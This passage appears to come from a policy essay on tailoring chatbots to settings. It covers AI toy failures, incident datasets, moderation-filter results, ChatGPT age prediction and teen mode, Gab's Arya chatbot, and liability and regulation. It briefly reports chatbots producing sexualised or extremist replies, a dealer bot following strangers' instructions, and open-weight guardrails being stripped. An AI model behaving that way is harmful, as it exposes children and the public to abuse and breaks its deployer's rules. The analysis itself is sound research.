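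Other testers found similar faults. In January 2026, Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, judged more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children (reported in Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). NBC News easily got a plush cat to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail (reported in Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*).

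In a BBC test in November 2026, a reporter asked a £75 plush toy called Doubao, which sellers market for children as young as three, how babies are made. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, reports that when she asked it to define the word "sexual", the toy apparently misheard her and replied, "I can't help with killing you." It then told her to call the emergency services and to move away from anything she could use to hurt herself. The reply resembles the crisis messages that general-purpose chatbots give to adults. If it originated as one of those messages, a safeguard designed for one setting was triggered in another, where it could frighten a small child.

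The BBC could not find out who made the toy, so nobody could explain the reply. It also tested Grem, a toy from the American company Curio, which directed the child to an adult when asked sensitive questions, such as how to run away from home. Both toys had the same audience and much the same purpose, so their different responses probably reflect how much care each maker took.

In most of these tests, the testers chose questions to expose faults. The results show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often a child playing with the toy would hear something unsuitable. Even so, a three-year-old may well ask about matches or babies without trying to get a bad answer, and is less able than an adult to ignore one.

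By late 2026 the reaction had spread from individual toys to the whole category. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported that a bunny for toddlers had given sexualised answers and was one of at least 28 AI toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. Fifty-two members of the British parliament then asked for such toys to come off sale until proven safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*). On 2 December, the campaign group Fairplay announced that Amazon was well on the way to removing most toys with AI chatbots from its site. Tangermann adds that eBay and other retailers had not followed.

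### Counting the incidents

Individual cases can't show which kind of chatbot goes wrong more often. *RealHarm*, by Le Jeune and colleagues, provides a larger sample of 68 conversations. They found that the main harm to the organisation that deployed the chatbot was to its reputation in 87 per cent of cases, legal in 11 per cent and financial in 2 per cent. The largest financial loss came after Google's Bard made a factual error in a promotional video, which contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company.

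About a fifth of the cases that damaged a reputation had severe consequences, and the deployer often took the chatbot offline. Le Jeune and colleagues name six severe cases: Tessa, Luda, DPD, Chevrolet, Tay and Google's AI Overview, which answers questions at the top of search results. Three of the six (Tessa and the DPD and Chevrolet chatbots) had a single defined purpose.

The researchers' dataset describes the chatbot in each conversation, but they did not compare general-purpose chatbots with purpose-built ones. Based on those descriptions, 37 conversations involved general-purpose chatbots and 21 involved purpose-built ones. The other 10 involved companions, fictional characters or products that are hard to classify. The table shows how many conversations in each group received each of the researchers' labels for what went wrong, with some similar labels combined. A conversation can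 have more than one label.

| What went wrong | General-purpose (37) | Purpose-built (21) | Companions, characters and others (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or invented information | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| Unsettling replies | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Prejudice, violence or abuse | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Replies that did not fit the conversation | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Breaking the deployer's rules or damaging its brand | 2 | 8 | 0 |
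| Bad guidance for vulnerable people | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The table leaves out one case of encouraging crime and two of violating privacy, all from general-purpose chatbots. Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement. Google's search summaries count as general-purpose here because people can ask them anything, while Galactica, a Meta model for scientific text, counts as purpose-built.

The third row is the most favourable to specialisation. None of the purpose-built chatbots' conversations was labelled for prejudice, violence or abuse, perhaps because an airline's assistant has little reason to discuss race or religion. Such remarks were common in the last column, which includes Luda and Tay. This fits the idea that a narrow task prevents such remarks better than a persona does.

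But eight of the nine replies that did not fit the conversation came from purpose-built chatbots, although specialisation should make replies fit better. Several of these chatbots were simple programs that did not understand the message, such as an AT&T assistant that kept asking a customer to repeat their request for a billing representative. A modern language model would probably have understood, so this row may reflect the age of the technology more than the chatbots' narrow purpose.

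Three of the five cases of bad guidance for vulnerable people came from the mental-health chatbots Tessa, Woebot and Wysa. People in distress seek out such chatbots, so each mistake is more likely to reach someone it can hurt. A fair comparison would have to count how many people in distress used each kind of chatbot.

Purpose-built chatbots make up a smaller share of another collection. Stanley and Lettie searched the AI Incident Database, a public archive of news reports, for "chatbot" or "LLM" and kept 52 incidents in which a system's output had caused harm or could have. Nine, or 17 per cent, involved purpose-built chatbots, compared with 31 per cent of the conversations in *RealHarm*. In one of the nine, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a bereaved customer about a discount. *RealHarm* drew on the same archive but also on social media, where customers post short exchanges that no newspaper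 would report. The share therefore depends a good deal on where researchers look.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined a broader sample of 499 incidents from two public archives. It found "failure to comply with contextual norms" in 36 incidents (7 per cent) and malicious use in 198 (40 per cent). These figures are only weak evidence that fitting chatbots to their settings would prevent few incidents, because more than half of the sample involved systems that produce images, video, sound or a mixture, and much of the malicious use consisted of deepfakes. The contextual-norms label is also a poor measure of tact, since it covers any failure to meet users' expectations, including gibberish.

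### What a filter would have caught

A deployer that can't rely on its chatbot to respond appropriately might add a guardrail. The table gives Le Jeune and colleagues' full results for ten moderation systems and three general-purpose models, tested on 68 bad conversations and 68 corrected ones.

| System | Bad conversations flagged | Corrected conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
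| LangChain's evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a list of hazards | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a list of hazards | 60 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with a list of hazards | 51 | 2 |

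LLM Guard caught the most bad conversations of the ten moderation systems, but it also flagged 51 per cent of the corrected ones. (The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent, which is the share of LLM Guard's flags that were mistaken.) A parcel company might reasonably prefer an occasional rude reply to a filter that blocks half of its chatbot's good answers. Azure's system wrongly flagged only one corrected conversation but missed more than half of the bad ones.

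Generic filters screen for content such as hate and threats, and an offer to sell a car for a dollar contains neither. To catch it, a filter needs rules about what a car dealer's assistant may promise. The three general-purpose models did better partly because their list of hazards included unauthorised commitments and damage to a company's brand. This modestly supports context-specific deployment, because a filter given the deployer's rules can catch errors that a generic one can't.

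### Why the counts can't settle the comparison

The number of incidents that reach a public archive depends on three things:

reported incidents = conversations × error rate × chance that someone reports an error

The fifth premise is about the error rate, but the archives record only the number of reports. *RealHarm* has 37 conversations with general-purpose chatbots and 21 with purpose-built ones. If errors by both kinds were equally likely to be reported, the relative error rates depend on how many conversations each kind held. If both held the same number, the general-purpose chatbots were about 1.8 times as error-prone. If the general-purpose chatbots held ten times as many, the purpose-built ones were nearly six times as error-prone. If the purpose-built chatbots held ten times as many, the general-purpose ones were about 18 times as error-prone. Neither *RealHarm* nor the other two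 collections gives the totals needed to determine which estimate is closest.

Famous chatbots also get far more press attention than little-known ones, so their failures are more likely to be reported. Li and colleagues warn that public archives probably contain too many sensational cases, such as deepfakes of famous people, and too few of the faults that companies find in their own products and have no duty to disclose. Archives of single events also miss harms that build up slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot that flatters them.

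*RealHarm* is small enough that a few products can dominate it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot alone accounts for 11 of the 37 general-purpose conversations. If we count products instead of conversations, and treat Bing and its successor Copilot as one, the order reverses, with 17 purpose-built chatbots and 10 named general-purpose ones. Neither count is more correct, and Le Jeune and colleagues advise against using the collection as a quantitative benchmark.

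It is also unclear whether a chatbot counts as purpose-built when it runs on a general-purpose model. The Chevrolet dealer's assistant and FoloToy's bear both ran on OpenAI's technology and could talk about far more than cars or bedtime stories. One could blame such failures on specialisation, or say that the deployer had hardly specialised the chatbot and had only renamed a general-purpose one. The second explanation seems closer to the truth for the dealer's assistant, which readily discussed a competitor's cars and followed strangers' instructions.

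A controlled experiment would be more informative than a larger archive. Researchers could give one copy of a model the instructions and filters of a purpose-built product, leave another copy unmodified, and send both the same messages. The messages should be a representative sample of those the product's customers send, including the few who try to provoke inappropriate answers. Judges who didn't know which copy had written each answer could then count the errors that specialisation removed and the new ones it introduced.

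## Separating users by age and by chosen mode

Separating users by age is the largest attempt so far to give different audiences different rules within one product. Pressure to do this grew in August 2025, when Reuters published the contents of a leaked Meta document. Willison (2025) describes it as more than 200 pages defining what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. The rules let a chatbot have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, according to the Reuters story carried by Dawn, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

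eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* reports that a section of Meta's document dealt with users who describe themselves as children. The document also noted that an acceptable answer was not necessarily an ideal one. Meta had written a separate standard for children, so the problem was a bad standard rather than missing information about the setting.

Hardly anyone defended the rule, so this was not a clash between audiences either. Meta called it an error, but the American senator Markey wrote to the company that its legal, policy and engineering staff had reportedly approved the document. Another senator, Hawley (2025), complained in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* that Meta had withdrawn the rules only after they became public. Two weeks later, Common Sense Media (2025) advised that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI,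 which was open to users from the age of 13.

### What companies and lawmakers did

That month, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents block private chats with its AI characters, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until it had built a new version. Teenagers could still use its general assistant.

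Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went further. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Parents had sued the company, and the best-known case concerned a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of conversation with one of its characters. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message breaking a rule, so a filter that checks one reply at a time would miss it. Ending the chats avoids having to detect the danger, but it ends harmless chats too.

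California passed an early law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines these chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, and it exempts bots that only do customer service. Every operator must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

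The word "knows" limits these extra duties, because the law doesn't require companies to find out their users' ages. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, avoids the difficulty by requiring companies to regularly remind users of all ages that the chatbot isn't human. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* calls age-verification rules a patchwork and argues that verification can only be a starting point.

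OpenAI began using a model to estimate ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026. The model considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general topics of conversation. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the stricter rules, which reduce graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, material that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play.

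In August 2026, OpenAI expanded these protections into ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17. Ortutay (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* that the chatbot must not imply that it is conscious or has personal feelings for the user, and that it is supposed to guide pupils through their homework instead of giving them answers. Common Sense Media found that the teen version is a collection of settings, prompts, filters and interface features that ChatGPT switches on for certain accounts, not a separate app.

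### The arithmetic of guessing ages

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are minors. Its age-prediction system correctly identifies 90 of them and wrongly classifies 5 per cent of the adults as minors.

| | Gets the teen version | Gets the adult version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Ten minors get the adult version. Of the 135 people the system treats as minors, 45, or one in three, are adults. The share is this high even though the system correctly identifies 95 per cent of adults, because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

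The proportions would be very different for a product popular with teenagers. If 500 of the 1,000 users were minors and the system were equally accurate, only 25 of the 475 people it flagged would be adults. But 50 minors would get the adult version, making up nearly a tenth of its users.

The company can catch more minors by flagging everyone it is unsure about. Suppose this raises the number of minors it recognises among the original 1,000 users from 90 to 98, but also raises the share of adults it wrongly flags from 5 to 20 per cent. Eight more minors get the right version and 135 more adults get the wrong one, or about 17 adults for each minor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each mistake matters. An adult who wants help with a spreadsheet may never notice the teen version, but a novelist writing a violent scene probably will.

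The published error rate for minors is close to the one in the example. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI's system classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults, and about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. The system may have improved since then.

OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rate for adults. If ChatGPT has about 900 million adult users, each percentage point of error puts 9 million of them in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults placed in that version, but complaints can't establish how common the mistake is. They also underrepresent the opposite error, because teenagers who get the adult version usually have no reason to object.

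### Correcting a wrong guess

An adult can leave the teen version by proving their age to Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. According to OpenAI's help page, Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once the adult has proved their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

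In the example above, if 40 of the 45 misclassified adults went through this procedure, only five would remain in the wrong version. But those 40 would have to show their face or passport to a company they may never have heard of, because of the system's error. TechRadar found that many users minded the extra step less than being misclassified and then having to reveal more about themselves to correct the mistake. On Nissenbaum's account of privacy, deleting the document quickly helps, but some users may still feel that they shouldn't have to show a passport to ask a chatbot for a recipe.

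The procedure does not help the ten minors in the adult version, because nobody asks them for proof of age. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky support separate versions for minors in principle, but they asked at the launch how well OpenAI could detect teenagers who had given a false age or were not logged in.

Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky's organisation, then tested part of this in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers opened accounts as 19-year-olds and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after the testers told the chatbot they were 13 and it acknowledged this. OpenAI had promised in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) to switch users automatically if they stated an age between 13 and 17, though it may have meant the age given at registration.

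A few test accounts can't establish an error rate, and adult testers may not use ChatGPT at the same hours or in the same way as real teenagers. But a user who says "I'm 13" has given the chatbot about the clearest information it could get. The model's reply evidently reflected this, but the system that chooses the rules did not act on it. The missing-context argument doesn't explain this failure, because part of the product already had the information.

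### How the teen version behaves

Identifying a user as a teenager helps only if the teen version behaves better. Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched and half after, and gave it the worst possible rating for under-18s.

The chatbot refused explicit sexual role play, but it failed to direct the user to help in more than a quarter of the cases where child psychiatrists had decided beforehand that it should. Parents who link their account to their child's are supposed to get an alert when a conversation suggests serious danger. The testers held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour each, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked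 for longer.

Homework help got worse by the product's own standard. When a pupil asked for a finished assignment with the tutoring mode off, ChatGPT showed a reminder to use that mode in 91 per cent of tests, but it completed the assignment in all 80 tests, up from about 80 per cent before the launch. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026) that the new version wasn't acting very differently from the old one in the respects parents would care about (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

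Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new settings may not explain every difference. The prompts also focused on crises, which are a small part of what teenagers ask about. Still, the tests used accounts that ChatGPT already treated as teenagers', so faulty age prediction can't explain the results.

Reviews of other companies' versions for children have been similar. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) judged that Gemini's versions for under-13s and for teenagers appeared to be the adult product with some extra safety features. Grok has a Kids Mode that somebody has to switch on, which removes the need to guess the user's age, but Common Sense Media found that this mode also posed unacceptable risks to under-18s.

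Adding restrictions to an adult product could work, and it is roughly what Leibo and colleagues propose with their tree of models. But a filter only removes content, and a distressed 13-year-old may need a different kind of answer than an adult would. ChatGPT for Teens also serves both 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, who need different answers.

### Incidents involving children

Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system harmed somebody under 18 or plausibly could have. Most came from the OECD's incident monitor and the rest from two other public archives. Two researchers independently assigned each incident a main failure, the one most directly connected with the harm, and then settled disagreements by discussion.

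| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and oversight | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

The largest single category, with 398 incidents, was "violation of contextual norms", which comes under deployment. In one example, My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat in 2023, discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Snap had the users' stated ages and could have used them to set stricter rules.

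The 30 per cent share is about four times the 7 per cent that Li and colleagues found in their sample of incidents affecting people of all ages. This could mean that a standard set for adults fits children particularly badly, as we would expect from the third premise. But the category covers much more than such mismatches. It includes 138 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation, many of which involved sexual images of real children. Such images are wrong in every setting, so they don't show that a default suits one audience but not another.

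The label is also hard to apply. On a sample of 150 incidents, the two researchers' agreement about the main failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, and Jiao and colleagues would want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. The two researchers disagreed most about whether an incident breached contextual norms or regulations, and whether it involved deliberate misuse or merely improper use. The sample also goes well beyond chatbots, including video recommendations, a driverless taxi and a school security system that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun.

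Jiao and colleagues conclude that a model can pass every safety benchmark and still do severe harm in a product for children. They describe how this could happen with a companion app. The app asks users how old they are, but nobody checks the answer. The app store's age limit doesn't control what the app's characters say. The model passes its safety tests, but these assess one reply at a time, while dependence on the chatbot develops over weeks.

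This is plausible and fits the Character.AI case, but the incident counts don't prove it because the researchers did not record which models had passed which benchmarks. An incident coded as a deployment failure may also have involved a model that would have done badly on a benchmark.

A more definite limitation of age prediction is that many of the children harmed in the collection's incidents were not users. In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Estimating the user's age could not have protected the girls, who had never opened the app. The same was true of the people in Grok's sexualised images, so age prediction can't replace baseline limits.

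### Talkie and the adults-only label

In November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, from its App Store worldwide. Reuters' *Sexualised messages to minors* (2026) reports that the removal followed allegations about messages the app's AI characters had sent to children. According to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026), parents in Australia and the United States had told ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism about sexual and verbally abusive conversations. Apple acted after the journalists asked it for comment. Talkie was still on Google Play that week, where it had more than 50 million downloads.

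Both stores rated Talkie 18+, but *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026) reports that the app excluded only users under 14 or under 16, depending on the country, and let users state their own age. A 16-year-old could therefore get into an app rated for adults without lying about their age.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that a person who opens an app accepts its norms. Talkie is a hard case for that idea. An adult who opens a romantic companion app has some idea of what to expect and may like it. A child who opens the same app has made the same choice, but few people would say that this makes the characters' messages acceptable. Separate apps need a way to keep the wrong audience out, particularly when the content would harm that audience. Many adults would also object to verbal abuse, so keeping children out would not have dealt with every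 complaint.

### The adult mode that OpenAI did not launch

Separating users by age is also meant to free adults from rules written for children. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument in October 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*, he said the company had made ChatGPT very restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many others. With better age checks, he said, the company could relax most restrictions and allow erotica for verified adults.

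OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT caused controversy before the feature was released. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman was surprised by the attention and replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". The Decoder reports that the company's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, and that one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI postponed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). That September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that the restrictions on erotica remained.

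Better age checks would answer only some of the objections. Altman's original reason for the strict rules was people's mental health, and age checks would keep more teenagers out of the version with relaxed rules but would still let in vulnerable adults. To identify those adults, OpenAI would have to guess at its users' mental health, which is much more intrusive than estimating their age.

OpenAI could reduce the risk to teenagers by requiring proof of age from everyone who wants erotica, even those its system predicts are adults. The 12 per cent of minors whom the system mistakes for adults would then get access only if they could also fool Persona, for instance with an older sibling's help. This check would apply only to people who want erotica, but they would have to identify themselves to an outside company, and some would probably prefer an app without this requirement.

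Separating users by age has so far done less for adults than it was meant to do for teenagers. With separate standards, OpenAI can forbid romantic role play to a 14-year-old without forbidding it to everyone. But the erotica Altman promised adults is still unavailable, and adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers have fewer options than before.

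## Who sets the rules for each version, and who answers for it

OpenAI's plan for erotica caused a dispute before anyone could use the feature, and many of the objectors would probably never have turned it on. Leibo and colleagues concede that any separate version can provoke outrage among people who don't use it. If outsiders complain as much as users did before, separate versions may not reduce controversies even when each one suits its users.

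Some of these complaints are stronger than others. A parent who dislikes swearing loses little if a comedy app for adults allows it, so the parent should tolerate it. Holocaust denial can harm people who never open the chatbot, so limits on it should apply to every version. Many cases fall in between, such as an app that writes jokes about religion.

### Gab's chatbots

In January 2024 the far-right social network Gab launched a chatbot with 81 characters, including Galileo, Darwin and Adolf Hitler, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*. The Hitler character's page included a suggestion that users ask how he had improved life for German families. The World Jewish Congress and another organisation published a report calling Gab and its chatbots a "breeding ground for anti-Jewish hate speech and conspiracy theories", the Daily Dot reported. Few of the critics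 can have been regular users. In about 2022, 11 per cent of American adults had heard of Gab and 1 per cent regularly got news there, according to the Pew Research Center.

Gab's chatbot, Arya, works well by its owner's standards. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI apologised, but Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, called Grok's antisemitic posts "glorious", according to the Combat Antisemitism Movement's *MechaHitler and the New Age of Digital Antisemitism*. In an email quoted in Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI*, he told Gab's users that Arya had the same freedom "as a foundational feature".

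*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) compared Arya with nine mainstream chatbots. The researchers raised antisemitic, misogynist and anti-migrant ideas in conversations of ten exchanges and scored each answer for risk from 1 to 5. They rated 90% of Arya's 180 answers as high-risk, compared with about 3% of the other chatbots' 1,620. All three cases of Holocaust denial came from Arya.

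These results seem to conflict with *The Washington Post*'s finding that Arya mostly gave left-leaning arguments. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because *The Post* asked ordinary policy questions while Dukić and colleagues supplied extremist ideas for the chatbot to accept or reject. But Arya did more than agree, since it often introduced antisemitic claims that users had not raised. An admirer of Arya could still object to some of the scoring, because the researchers' list of harms includes encouraging legal political action and Arya consistently advised against violence.

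Arya has also reached people who did not choose it. From 12 July 2025, users of X could tag Gab's chatbot in a post and get a public reply. Within weeks it had posted over 56,000 replies, with about 9 million views, according to Blue Square Alliance Against Hate. About a quarter of its posts concerned antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel, a count that includes posts on these subjects whether or not they were antisemitic. A chatbot that suits Gab's members was therefore reaching a much wider public on a network with different norms.

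### What a base provider can do

Gab has not published how it built Arya, so we can't tell from its case how a base provider would respond. A similar network might ask to build its chatbot on a large company's model. The network's members could complain that a distant company was deciding what they may discuss if the company refused, while everyone else could blame the company for what its model wrote if it agreed.

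Leibo and colleagues treat this as a question of legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected by a powerful organisation's action consider it appropriate. They suggest involving many groups in writing the policy, so that it respects small communities without being unacceptable to others. This might work for swearing or jokes about religion, but a policy on Holocaust denial would probably not satisfy both the deniers and the survivors' families, so the provider would have to disappoint one side.

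A provider that runs its model on its own computers can stop a customer from using it, as OpenAI did with the maker of the Kumma bear. It has much less control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download and alter a copy. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that removing such a model's guardrails used to take time and expertise but has recently become much easier. In 2023, GNET (2023), a research network on extremism, described users of the forum 4chan altering Meta's LLaMA model to create a racist caricature. Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) describes an early-stage project by extremists to build their own system that promotes Nazi ideology.

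A ban by one provider would therefore not stop a determined group from having a chatbot, but it could make the group's work harder and keep the provider's product from being used for it. These seem good enough reasons to refuse a chatbot that denies the Holocaust. They are weaker for a chatbot whose views are merely unpopular, because the provider would be suppressing an opinion rather than preventing a clear harm.

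### Dividing the duties

Leibo and colleagues would divide such decisions among four levels of governance rather than leave them all to the base provider. They borrow this idea, called polycentric governance, from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how several bodies, each with limited authority, can manage something together. The examples in this table are invented.

| Level | What it decides | Example for a comedy-writing app |
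|---|---|---|
| User | Personal preferences, within everyone else's limits | No jokes about divorce |
| Deployer or community | The norms of the app or forum | Swearing is fine, but jokes about members' children are not |
| Base provider | Limits for every product that uses the model | No sexual content involving children |
| Government | The law, and standards for how the other levels make decisions | No defamation, and companies must disclose certain rules |

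*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) also favours many centres of oversight over "one institutional or moral chokepoint". Some of the co-authors work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea has some support among base providers' employees.

Gab's chatbot shows how much the scheme can depend on a single level. Gab's users and the company that deploys the chatbot both approve of its answers, and American law protects most Holocaust denial as free speech. That leaves only a base provider to object, and there may not be one. In Germany, where Holocaust denial is a crime, the government could act too.

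The scheme also works less well when one company operates at several levels. xAI makes Grok's model, deploys the chatbot and belongs to the same business as X, where Grok posts. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that one of Grok's own characters had instructions to be "a crazy conspiracist" and convince users that a secret cabal controls the world. Nobody outside the company had to approve this character, so formally dividing the duties would have made no difference.

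Distributors have no level of their own, although they have made some of the most effective decisions. Apple removed Talkie from its App Store, and Amazon began removing AI toys. Dukić and colleagues want the law to define the liability of distributors as well as developers and deployers, so that companies can't blame one another.

### Whether users can leave

Leibo and colleagues use a 1956 model by the economist Charles Tiebout to explain how switching between apps could discipline deployers. In the model, residents who can move easily settle in the towns whose public services and taxes they prefer, and badly run towns lose residents.

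Leaving a service is easy when people can take what they value with them. When the newsletter Platformer left its publishing service, Substack, after a dispute about moderation, it moved its subscribers' accounts to the new service without subscribers having to do anything. A chatbot user may be able to export old conversations, but another chatbot won't necessarily respond the same way, which can matter a great deal to people attached to a companion chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the model back for paying customers within days.

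People also use many chatbots they did not choose. A pupil has to use the school's tutoring chatbot, and an airline's passengers can't ask a rival airline's chatbot about their tickets. Purpose-built chatbots are often like this, so competition may be weakest for the products that would become more common if each setting had its own version.

Even if users could switch chatbots freely and easily, that would not help outsiders. People who object to Gab's chatbot but have never used it can't put pressure on Gab by leaving, and the users most likely to leave are the ones who might have complained from within.

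### Who is liable now

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot concerns Air Canada. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy and refused to pay. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Air Canada argued to a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable in February 2024.

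The ruling makes the company that deploys a chatbot liable to its customers, even if another company built the technology. Its reasoning depends on the setting, because people reasonably expect an airline's website to be right about the airline's fares. In May 2025, by contrast, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters. The court did so partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could be wrong and the journalist who received the answer did not believe it. The two cases involved different laws, but they suggest that a company may take on more liability when it gives a chatbot a narrow, official role.

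Courts have said less about base providers. That same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit over her 14-year-old son's death proceed against both Character.AI and Google. She claimed, among other things, that Google was liable as a component maker because it had helped build the underlying model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not establish how far a base provider's liability goes.

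The European Union's AI Act divides some duties in advance, though the ones described here do not require a chatbot's answers to be tactful. The Act calls a company that sells a chatbot under its own name a "provider" and an organisation that uses the product a "deployer". Suppose a start-up builds a tutoring chatbot on another company's model and sells it to a school. The model's maker must document the model and give the start-up the information it needs to meet its own obligations. The start-up must make sure that pupils know they are talking to an AI. The school, as deployer, has further duties if it uses the system for something the Act classes as high-risk, such as grading exams.

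*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why rules for general-purpose models tend to leave such things out. A regulator can test a system that ranks job applicants against its purpose, because the task is clear, the inputs are limited and other people can repeat the test. A general-purpose model might write both children's stories and legal documents. The stories raise questions about suitability for a child's age, and the documents raise questions about accuracy and confidentiality. A rule that covers both has to ignore these differences, so regulators rely instead on technical features such as the amount of computing used in training. Wang and colleagues argue that the resulting regulation is "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

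The AI Act has such a rule. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and requires the maker to assess and reduce that risk. But a deployer can make a chatbot bigoted with one sentence in the system prompt, which adds nothing to that total. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate particular uses and their effects, as California does with companion chatbots. This fits most questions of appropriateness, since they depend on the setting. Rules for the base model are better suited to dangers such as help with making biological weapons, which are much the same whichever product gives the help.

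### Governments that want a single standard

Some governments want to influence the default standard. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in which he complained that a major model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings. The order required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025 the White House budget office instructed agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

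The order applies to what the government buys, so formally it is one customer's specification. It also allows a model to express a partisan judgement if the user asks for one. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version. Whoever enforces the principles also has room to interpret them. For a while, America.gov's chatbot refused to say who won the 2020 election, although a requirement of historical accuracy would seem to favour answering.

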